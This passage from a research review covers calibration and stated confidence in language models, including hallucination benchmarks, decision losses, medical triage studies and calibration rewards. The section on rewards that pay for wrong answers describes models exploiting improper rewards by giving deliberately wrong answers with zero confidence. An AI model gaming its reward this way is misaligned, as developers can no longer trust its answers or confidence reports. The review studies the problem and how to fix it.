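### Better stated confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models usually express their confidence more accurately than ordinary models, although the results so far make them look less reliable. The paper compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions on six sets of questions. Each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The table gives the expected calibration error (lower is better) for three pairs on two sets of trivia questions.

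| Ordinary model and reasoning model | TriviaQA | NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.297 → 0.195 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.246 → 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.302 → 0.288 |

Higher accuracy doesn't explain the improvement. GLM-Z1 got 7 percentage points fewer of the NonambigQA questions right than GLM-4, and was still better calibrated.

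Considering alternatives before settling on an answer seems to be what matters. When the researchers edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning chains to remove the alternatives and changes of mind, its error on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Ordinary models could also gain from this kind of reasoning without further training. GLM-4's error fell from 0.150 to 0.029 after it saw three examples. Considering alternatives is an inductive skill, so these results are evidence that reasoning models are better at one part of induction. However, the reasoning models rarely stated a confidence below 55%, even on questions they often got wrong.

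These results are compatible with those of AbstentionBench. All the trivia questions have answers, and the prompt asks directly for a confidence level. A model with 60% confidence can report that figure when asked, but it may give only the answer in an ordinary conversation.

They also don't isolate the effect of RLVR. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) isolated it by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and testing it on a 2024 competition before and after training. Accuracy improved, but average confidence also rose, and a measure of overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362. This is a modest change in one model on one small test.

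*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that after RLVR, models' stated confidence clustered on a few values, which were the same for right and wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found this clustering after reinforcement learning. Such confidence values don't help users decide which answers to check, even if they are well calibrated.

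Reasoning at length seems to make a model's stated confidence more accurate, while training with a reward for correctness alone seems to make it less accurate. A typical reasoning model reasons at length and has been trained with such a reward. Yoon and colleagues' comparisons suggest that in 2025 the benefit of the reasoning was usually larger than the harm from the reward.

### Hallucination rates in late 2026

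*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to compare current models. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with no penalty for abstaining. A model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% sure.

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero on *AA-Omniscience*. GPT-6 Astra led a later leaderboard with 44. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that leaves out questions that had become too easy.

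Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so a net score of 67 means it gets about 12% wrong and abstains or gives a partial answer on about 9%. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that aren't correct, which for this model is 12/21, or about 57%. When Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't answer correctly, it is therefore more likely to give a wrong answer than to abstain or answer partially. The two best Gemini 4 models on this measure have a rate of 4%.

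The hallucination rate mostly measures how readily a model declines to answer. A model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is in third place at 8%. The Gemini 4 results still show that a leading model can very readily decline to answer when it lacks the knowledge.

OpenAI publishes its own hallucination rates, but it has changed them after publication. Fortune (2026) reported that the launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's rate as 4.2%, then as 2% later the same day. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was changed from 12.2% to 9.4%, and OpenAI continued to revise the figures. Both versions of the post show a large improvement between the two models, but the rates aren't comparable with Artificial Analysis's, which come from a different test.

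The Artificial Analysis questions test recall and supply no evidence to weigh. They also don't require a probability, so they can't measure calibration in the strict sense. A model could do well on them by distinguishing facts it has memorised from those it hasn't, and still tell the dog's owner to give 50 mg.

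## How do errors in belief affect decisions and advice?

A wrong probability doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 90% when it is 70% will take an umbrella either way. A model can also report a sensible probability, then recommend something that doesn't follow from it. To find out how much poor induction harms people, researchers have to separate errors in beliefs from errors in using them.

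### Belief loss and the residual

In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for a probability and, in a separate conversation, for a decision with stated losses. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for an infection. Treating a patient who doesn't have it carries a loss of 0.7, and failing to treat one who does carries a loss of 0.3. Given the evidence, the true probability of infection is 0.6, but the model reports 0.8.

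| Choice | Expected loss if the probability is 0.6 | Expected loss if it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Don't treat | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The right choice is not to treat, which has an expected loss of 0.18. Anyone who believed the model's 0.8 would treat, which has a true expected loss of 0.28. The difference of 0.10 is the belief loss.

The model's own decision may differ from the one its report implies. If it decides not to treat despite reporting 0.8, it has made the right choice and its total loss is zero. Sun and colleagues call the remainder the optimization residual, so that

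total loss = belief loss + residual

and the residual here is −0.10. A negative residual means that the decision was better than the reported belief, perhaps by luck, or because the model relied on a different belief when it decided. A model that correctly reported 0.6 and treated anyway would have no belief loss and a residual of +0.10.

With these costs, treatment makes sense only if the probability of infection is above 0.7, so a report of 0.1 would have done no harm, although it is much further from the truth than 0.8. If we swap the two costs, the threshold drops to 0.3. A report of 0.1 then leads to a belief loss of 0.30, while a report of 0.8 does no harm.

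So how harmful a wrong belief is depends on the decision, but we can average over decisions. If the two costs add up to 1 and every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average belief loss is half the squared error of the report, which is 0.02 for a report of 0.8 and 0.125 for a report of 0.1. This gives the Brier score a practical meaning, because its penalty for a wrong probability is proportional to this average loss.

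### Where current models lose

In the test problems, the model sees a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and then answers a question about a new case. Sun and colleagues used nine pairs of costs, with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, and divided each loss by the largest possible loss for that pair.

With no features or one, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning had zero loss at every threshold. So did Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models with high reasoning effort. The table shows the results with more features.

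| Model and reasoning effort | Belief loss, 3 features | Residual, 3 features | Belief loss, 5 features | Residual, 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, none | 0.017 | 0.131 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

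For the models that did perfectly on the simplest problems, most of the new loss came from beliefs. Switching off GPT-5.5's reasoning hardly changed its belief loss but made its residual much larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, decided about equally well with and without reasoning.

Sun and colleagues then gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities it had reported and asked only for the decisions. With medium reasoning, it always chose the action they implied. Without reasoning, it did so 88% of the time and got the short calculation wrong in the remaining cases. Without reasoning, its decisions also contradicted each other on 16% of the five-feature problems. A consistent decision-maker switches from yes to no once as the threshold rises, but GPT-5.5 switched back and forth, which no single probability can justify.

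The growth in belief loss seems to come at least partly from an assumption that the prompt doesn't state. In these problems, the outcome depends only on *how many* features a case has, so the ideal reasoner pools all past cases with the same number. A model that isn't told this might use only the past cases that match the new one exactly. When Sun and colleagues used those exact matches as the standard, GPT-5.5's total loss on the five-feature problems (with medium reasoning) fell from 0.021 to about zero, so it had apparently made a different assumption and then calculated almost perfectly.

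But the assumption wasn't very good. If the new case has two of the five features, 50 past cases are spread across ten possible combinations, so only about five match it exactly. Five cases are hardly better evidence than our tennis player's four matches. A careful statistician would also give some weight to similar cases. The model has no trouble with the arithmetic, so this is a weakness in its induction.

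### Training beliefs, decisions or both

Sun and colleagues tested whether training a model to state better beliefs would fix its decisions. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and used three tasks. One was the five-feature problem. In another, the model read a description of the atmosphere and decided whether to issue a hail warning. In the third, it read a clinical note and decided whether to send a patient for further evaluation of a possible respiratory infection. All three tasks come from explicit probability models, so the researchers could calculate the true probabilities.

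They compared four rewards:

- **Beliefs only:** 1 minus the squared error of the reported probability.
- **Decisions only:** 1 minus the total loss of the chosen action.
- **Both, separately:** half the training examples ask for a probability and half for a decision.
- **Belief, then decision:** the model reports a probability, then earns a second reward for choosing the action that its report implies.

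The table gives the change from the original model, so a more negative number is a bigger improvement. "Separate" means the researchers asked for the belief and the decision in different conversations. "Together" means the model decided just after reporting its belief.

| Reward | Weather: belief loss | Weather: total, separate | Weather: total, together | Clinical: belief loss | Clinical: total, separate | Clinical: total, together |
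|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs only | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 | −0.079 | −0.025 | −0.037 |
| Decisions only | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 | −0.035 | −0.180 | −0.073 |
| Both, separately | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 | −0.069 | −0.153 | −0.089 |
| Belief, then decision | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 | −0.076 | −0.042 | −0.114 |

Training on beliefs alone made the weather model's probabilities much better, but its decisions barely improved unless it had just stated its belief. Training on decisions alone improved its decisions much more than its probabilities. When the decision-trained model had to state a probability first, it lost most of its gain on the weather task, presumably because it then followed its own poor estimate. Asking a model to give a probability before it decides could therefore make its advice worse.

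The five-feature task was an exception, where training on beliefs reduced the total loss by 0.031 with separate questions, about twice as much as training on decisions (0.015). Training on both, separately, did well on all three tasks in both formats.

Decisions-only training improved the model's stated beliefs only a little, which supports the claim that the usual reward misses something. The improvement was small even though the decisions-only reward was more informative than a right-or-wrong mark. It scored each decision against the true probability, so it never penalized a good decision for bad luck. To decide correctly at all nine thresholds, a model has to act as if it knew the probability to within about 0.1.

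Sun and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 3.1 8B and found broadly similar results, though some were worse. On the weather task, training Llama on beliefs alone increased its total loss by 0.04, even when it had just stated its belief. Both models are small, and it is unknown whether a leading model would show the same split between its stated beliefs and its actions after training.

### Agents that answer too soon

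In Sun and colleagues' problems, all the evidence is in the prompt. An agent that can gather more evidence also has to decide when to stop, and it can get this wrong even if its belief is right. In an example from *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it. The agent writes "Possible: cups 2, 4" and then answers "cup 4" without lifting another cup.

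Sin and colleagues tested three open models that can process images, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, on three sets of tasks:

- HiddenGames has seven tasks, including the cups and Minesweeper.
- Pro-Worlds has 15 visual puzzles in which the agent sees a large picture through a small window and has up to 35 moves to work out what it shows.
- RoboQuest takes place in simulated kitchens, where a robot might have to find the odd parcel by weighing several.

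In the first two, a program can calculate the exact posterior after every move. The researchers call an answer premature if the most likely possibility still has a probability below 95%. In the kitchens, where there is no exact posterior, an answer is premature if the agent hasn't yet seen everything the task requires.

Between 76% and 87% of the original models' answers were premature, depending on the model. Agents still answered prematurely when they wrote down the possible answers before each move. When the evidence was insufficient and the agent's own list still had several answers, the agent answered on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the tasks, despite instructions to answer only when the evidence identified the answer. Sin and colleagues also sent back each agent's first answer once, with a request to check it. This raised accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points in the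 kitchens but by less than two points elsewhere.

An ordinary reward for the final answer would encourage the guess about cup 4, which is right half the time. Sin and colleagues instead calculate what a well-informed player would do given the exact posterior, and reward the agent for acting like that player. With two cups left, lifting either one scores about 0, while guessing scores −7.42 even if the guess is right. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB). The name is slightly misleading, because the reward depends on the simulator's posterior and not on the beliefs the agent states.

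The table shows the accuracy of one of the models, Qwen3-VL-4B. The agents practised only on HiddenGames tasks, so the other two columns test transfer.

| Training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 17% | 28% |
| None, but lists possible answers | 25% | 18% | 34% |
| GRPO, rewarded for the final answer | 25% | 15% | 24% |
| RLVB | 36% | 29% | 61% |
| Rewarded only for an accurate list | 25% | 15% | 20% |

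RLVB raised accuracy by an average of 17 points across all three models, and about 4 of those points came from listing the possible answers. GRPO lowered accuracy by one point on average. In many groups no attempt succeeded, so GRPO had nothing to learn from.

RLVB changed how the agents acted on their beliefs much more than it changed the beliefs. It worked by making the agents wait for more evidence before answering. The share of episodes in which they answered with sufficient evidence rose from 8% to 51% on HiddenGames, from 0.4% to 12% on Pro-Worlds and from 36% to 74% in the kitchens. When the evidence was insufficient and their list had several answers on it, they answered on at most 2.2% of turns. Their lists weren't consistently more accurate than before, and their moves were no more informative. Given the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more likely to be right.

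The last row of the table shows the reverse of Sun and colleagues' result for beliefs-only training. Adding a reward for the list to RLVB didn't help either. It taught agents to rely on a list that was often wrong, and they nearly always answered once that list was down to one possibility. On HiddenGames, Qwen3-VL-4B with the extra reward answered on 98% of such turns when the evidence left one answer, and on 95% when it left several. Without the extra reward, the figures were 83% and 44%.

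Patience also had drawbacks. The share of HiddenGames episodes that ended without an answer rose from 7% to 19%, almost all of them in Minesweeper, where agents kept making moves that revealed nothing new. Wrong answers given even with enough evidence rose from 2–4% of all episodes to 10–15%, mostly because agents misread what they saw.

Premature commitment also affects larger models. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents run experiments to diagnose a hidden cause. One agent settled on a diagnosis that the 22nd of its 24 experiments then refuted. The diagnosis predicted a reading of 0.79 and the result was 0.60, but the agent had already committed to its answer. When models were given the predictions of each possible diagnosis, GPT-4o succeeded 98% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 100%. When they had to investigate for themselves, their success rates fell to 9% and 58%.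 Both were good at matching results to predictions but had trouble working out the predictions and choosing what to test.

### Revising a diagnosis

The evidence so far comes from simulated problems, where researchers can measure the loss exactly but no one is harmed. Medical studies are closer to practice. They have measured wrong or badly judged answers but not what happened to patients who followed them, so harm to patients remains an inference.

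Medical schools use script concordance tests to see how students revise a judgement. A question might describe a patient with sudden chest pain, suggest a heart attack, and add that the pain gets worse when the patient breathes in. The student rates how much the new fact raises or lowers the likelihood of a heart attack, and scores well by agreeing with a panel of experts who rated the same question.

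Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues gave 750 of these questions to language models. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covers four models, and the version published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 covers ten. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists the published scores. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, o1-preview at 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 at 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.1%. The models did about as well as medical students on several of the question sets, but worse than senior residents and attending physicians.

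In 30% of the questions, the new fact was irrelevant, as an appendix removed at age twelve would be for the patient with chest pain. According to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, the models treated these facts as significant about 90% of the time. Reasoning models also chose the strongest ratings too often.

This looks like the over-committed induction the hypothesis predicts. The University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) reports that some changes meant to improve reasoning made the overconfidence worse. But the best model was a reasoning model, and the models differed in much more than their reasoning training. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* suggests that RLVR isn't the main cause. It measured confidence by how consistently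 a model repeated an answer, and found that o1 and DeepSeek R1 were overconfident. But DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, was also overconfident, and smaller models such as GPT-4o mini were even more so.

Experts can also share a bias, but a shared bias can't easily explain the red herrings, because it is hard to see how the old appendix could matter.

The newer evidence on early diagnosis conflicts. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes an April 2026 study that gave 21 models 29 published cases, one step at a time. The models were good at the final diagnosis, when they had all the information. At the start, every model failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that might explain the symptoms. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that reasoning models did better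 than earlier ones but had the same weakness.

A 2026 study in *Science* found that o1 outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks. epocrates reports that o1's list of diagnoses included the correct one in 78% of 143 published cases. The study also compared the model with two attending physicians on the same emergency patients. allenlimd notes in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the model scored 67% at triage, compared with 50–55% for the physicians, but that the gap was no longer statistically significant by admission. The model's lead was therefore clearest when the least information was available, which is the opposite of what the other study would suggest.

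Grading may explain part of the conflict, because a list can contain the correct diagnosis and still omit other conditions that a doctor ought to rule out. If so, the models are good at guessing the answer early but bad at listing the alternatives. In addition, the *Science* study compares a model with real doctors, who evidently find early diagnosis difficult too.

### The same case, as a label and as advice

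Medical advice shows a gap similar to the one between a model's belief and its decision. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models how urgently a person needed care, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department immediately. In one format, the model chose one of four levels. In the other, it replied as it would to a user, and GPT-4.1 judged which level the reply conveyed. The table gives error rates on 527 cases with a clear answer.

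| Model | Too low, as a label | Too low, in conversation | Too high, as a label | Too high, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | 25.6% | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 16.5% | 18.2% | 6.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate model at choosing an urgency level, but its conversational replies understated the urgency in a quarter of cases. When a model's chosen level and its conversational reply differed, the reply was less urgent 91% of the time on average. In emergencies, a typical reply first suggested calling the doctor and only later mentioned the reasons to go to hospital.

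Better induction wouldn't fix this, because the model had often judged the urgency correctly when asked for a label. The amount of harm such replies do is also uncertain. A patient might well go to hospital after reading the whole reply, but might not after reading only the first line. Linzmayer and colleagues measured the urgency conveyed, not how people acted on it, and they warn against treating the scores as evidence about safety in real use.

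They also collected 217 cases on which emergency physicians disagreed. Each model answered five times, and its answers were generally more concentrated on one level than the physicians' were. As with the biased coin, a model could give the same answer five times and still be unsure. GPT-5.4 could describe the uncertainty well, at least after seeing how the physicians had voted. A reviewing physician rated its explanation of the physicians' disagreement at least 4 out of 5 in all 20 cases examined.

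Newer models appear to judge urgency better. Cortico Health scored 20 models on 900 cases in its own benchmark, *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*. It reports that GPT-5.2 missed 2% of serious cases and escalated 40% of benign ones. The six best models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, missed 1.9% to 2.5% of serious cases but escalated only 27% to 29% of benign ones.

The best models raise fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2 but miss about as many serious cases, so they must be better at telling serious cases from benign ones. If they had only required stronger evidence before escalating, they would have missed more serious cases. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 are seriously ill, GPT-5.2 would miss 2 and escalate 360 unnecessarily. A model that misses 2.2% of serious cases and escalates 28% of benign ones would also miss about 2, but would escalate only 252 unnecessarily.

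As with the infection, whether 252 is too many depends on how much worse a missed illness is than an unnecessary visit. If it is a hundred times as bad, the unnecessary visits do more total harm than the two missed illnesses, and the model should probably escalate less. If it is a thousand times as bad, the missed illnesses do far more harm.

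## Can scoring stated probabilities repair the reward?

Sun and colleagues could reward a model for accurate beliefs about hail and infections because they had built the problems and knew the true probabilities. Most training questions come with only an answer, but a proper scoring rule needs nothing more. Under such a rule, a model earns its best average score by stating the true probability, even if nobody ever learns what that probability is.

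Suppose once more that answer A has a 0.7 chance of being right. If a model states a confidence of *q*, its squared error is (1 − *q*)² when A is right and *q*² when A is wrong. The expected error is

0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*² = 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)²

Stating 0.7 therefore costs 0.21 on average, stating 0.5 costs 0.25, and stating 1 costs 0.30.

### Correctness minus the squared error

Penalising only the squared error would backfire. A model that answers "banana" to every question with a confidence of 0 would have no error, so it would score better than a model that honestly gives A a 0.7 chance.

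Damani, Puri and colleagues avoid this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* by keeping the ordinary reward and subtracting the squared error from it. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows what a model earns for answering A.

| Stated confidence | If A is right | If A is wrong | Average, when A has a 0.7 chance |
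|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

An ordinary right-or-wrong reward would average 0.7 in every row. If the answer is right with probability *p* and the model states probability *q*, the average RLCR reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². This is highest when *q* equals *p*, where it is *p*², or 0.49 for answer A and 0.09 for answer B. The most likely answer therefore still earns a higher average reward, and the model is now also rewarded for accurately stating how likely that answer is to be right.

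RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain, though. If the verifier counts "I don't know" as wrong, that response earns at most 0, while an answer with some chance of being right can earn slightly more on average. The model still does best to guess Kalai's birthday, but with a stated confidence of about 1 in 365, and a user who sees that figure will ignore the guess.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different paragraphs. In two-thirds of the training questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar tests covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

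| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tests | ECE on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR, plus a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR kept nearly all of the RLVR model's accuracy and removed most of its calibration error. The RLVR model's error of 0.37 is what a model with 63% accuracy would get if it gave 100% confidence every time. The comparison is a little unfair to the RLVR model, which was never trained to state a confidence. RLCR's confidence was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong HotpotQA answer, the right one has the higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for the RLVR model.

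Prompting the RLVR model to analyse its own uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, RLCR lowered the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). On unfamiliar subjects, the error fell from 0.49 to 0.25, but a model whose confidence is off by 25 points on average is still unreliable. The RLCR model also stated confidences that added up to more than 100% for contradictory answers to unfamiliar questions, though less often than the RLVR model did.

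The classifier in the third row is a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. It came fairly close to RLCR, but it requires training and running two large models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* calls for comparing the two approaches with equal data and computing power, which would show whether the confidence has to come from the model that gives the answers.

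### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards are safe from the "banana" trick. Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a right answer with confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. A safe reward must give the highest expected score for reporting confidence honestly. As confidence rises, *f* must never decrease and *g* must never increase. At zero confidence, the reward for a right answer must be at least as high as the reward for a wrong one.

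That last condition matters because an honest model's average reward changes with its chance of being right, *p*, at a rate of *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*). If this difference is negative anywhere, the model can gain by choosing an answer less likely to be right. The difference is smallest at zero confidence, so only that point needs checking.

RLCR only just passes, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 when the stated confidence is zero. If we double the weight on the squared error, a right answer with zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one still earns 0. An honest model that is right with probability *p* then averages 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. On such questions, the model earns more by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic score creates the same incentive when *p* is below about 0.65.

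Tan and colleagues trained small models with these rewards. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness, double squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness, logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
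| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The losses were proportionally largest on hard questions, as the theory predicts. But models don't always learn to exploit the reward. On one set of mathematics problems, doubling the squared-error penalty caused almost no loss.

Some of the wrong answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. It seems unfair to call this cheating, since a model that is less than 50% sure of an answer may well be right to withhold it. But "Unknown" earns the same reward as a nonsense answer like "banana", so the developer can't count on getting "Unknown", which is more useful.

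The same analysis connects RLCR to the exam that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which the penalty for an error depends on a confidence threshold, *t*. Suppose the examiner draws *t* at random after the model has stated its confidence, and treats the answer as an abstention if the confidence is below *t*. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the reward over these thresholds always gives a safe reward. If the examiner draws low thresholds more often than high ones, in proportion to 1 − *t*, the average is exactly the RLCR reward. With a random threshold, unlike a fixed one, the model has to distinguish a confidence of 0.8 from one of 0.99.

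### How GRPO distorts a proper score

A proper scoring rule doesn't help if the training algorithm then changes what it rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that GRPO does this when it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and a group contains two reports, 0.7 and 0.8. If the event happens, 0.8 has the smaller squared error, by 0.05. If it doesn't, 0.7 has the smaller squared error, by 0.15. On average, 0.7 is better by 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01, as it should be, since it is the true probability.

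Dividing by the standard deviation removes the sizes of these differences. In a group of two, the higher-scoring report always gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. The report of 0.8 scores higher 70% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training moves the model towards it. Training would favour 0.9 over 0.8 in the same way. An overconfident report usually scores slightly higher and occasionally scores much lower, but after the division both differences count equally.

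Larger groups have the same problem. When the reports cluster tightly around a value *q*, the rewards are about *q*/(1 − *q*) times as spread out when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by that spread has roughly the effect of multiplying the true odds by *q*/(1 − *q*). If the true odds are 7 to 3 and the reports are near 0.7, the effective odds are 49 to 9, so training pushes the reports towards 0.84. Once they reach 0.84, it pushes them towards 0.93, and so on towards certainty. This holds for both squared error and the logarithmic score.

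Bereket and Leskovec used the logarithmic score in two experiments. In the first, a very simple model had to learn the success rates of 20 invented categories from 10,000 yes-or-no outcomes. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disrupting a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, using results from laboratory experiments.

| Algorithm | ECE, invented data | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
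|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

On the invented data, GRPO gave the highest available probability, 0.99, to every category with a true rate above one half, and the lowest, 0.01, to every category below one half. Removing the division fixed this, and PPO, which doesn't divide, was unaffected. Accuracy was almost the same in every row, so a developer who tracked only accuracy wouldn't notice the problem.

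This is why Levy's later note about the division weakens the finding that a model learned so little from random outcomes. Damani and colleagues left the division out of RLCR.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues argue that a combined reward has a deeper flaw, because when a model is overconfident, the changes that would improve its accuracy conflict with those that would improve its calibration. As evidence, they report that RLCR made Qwen3-8B much better calibrated on a 2024 mathematics competition, but that its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% after ordinary GRPO.

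The proof assumes that each possible answer has a fixed confidence, and that right answers tend to have higher confidence. Shifting probability towards right answers then raises the model's average confidence, which is bad for a model that is already too confident.

However, the proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, although training is meant to improve accuracy. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and its confidence is 0.9 in the right ones and 0.7 in the wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.78, which is 38 points too high. If training raises accuracy to 50%, average confidence rises to 0.80 and the gap shrinks to 30 points. Because confidences lie between 0 and 1, shifting answers from wrong to right cannot raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy. So if we measure calibration by this gap and let accuracy change, the conflict disappears.

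Accuracy and calibration also do not conflict at RLCR's optimum, because the model can lower its stated confidence without changing its answer. They may still interfere with each other in practice, since the same parameters produce both the answer and the confidence, and a noisy training signal for one can disturb the other.

Ma and colleagues' solution, DCPO, rewards the two parts of a response separately. The reasoning and answer earn the usual reward for correctness. The confidence earns a reward for being close to a target that combines whether that answer was right with the share of the group's answers that were right. Averaged over five mathematics tests, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR.

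GRPO alone scored 60.4%, but only 57.4% when the model had to state its confidence. RLCR scored less than a point below that second figure. Much of RLCR's apparent loss may therefore come from having to state a confidence at all, and DCPO's real achievement may be avoiding that loss.

DCPO also has a theoretical weakness. Tan and colleagues point out that its confidence reward isn't a proper score, because it uses the absolute difference from the target instead of the squared difference. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right and the model can't distinguish them from the wrong ones. If the target is an equal blend, it is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones, and the model gets the highest expected reward by always stating 0.85. DCPO's low calibration error shows that this weakness needn't ruin the results, but the reward doesn't guarantee honest confidence reports.

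*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The model loses reward for any gap between the two confidences if the answer is right, and for confidence in its reasoning if the answer is wrong. The aim is to stop a model from stating high confidence in an answer when it has low confidence in the reasoning behind it.

After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B was slightly more accurate on unfamiliar subjects with RL-ARC than with RLCR (47.3% against 46.0%) and slightly better calibrated (an error of 0.16 against 0.20). But RL-ARC's reward isn't proper either. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 0.7 chance of being right maximises its reward by stating a confidence of about 0.58 in the answer and 0.40 in the reasoning.

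A bias towards lower confidence would reduce the error of any model that tends to be overconfident, as most models are on unfamiliar subjects, but it wouldn't help a user decide which answers to trust. With either method, Qwen2.5-7B had a 54% chance of giving a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one. For the newer Qwen3-8B, that chance rose from 66% to 69%, so RL-ARC may have done more than lower that model's confidence.

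### Several answers with probabilities

All of these methods produce one answer and one confidence. A doctor seeing the patient with a fever and abdominal pain would also want the alternatives. Puri and colleagues therefore train a model to list several different answers, usually three, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers on the list, minus the average squared error of the confidences. In one example, the model gives tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30.

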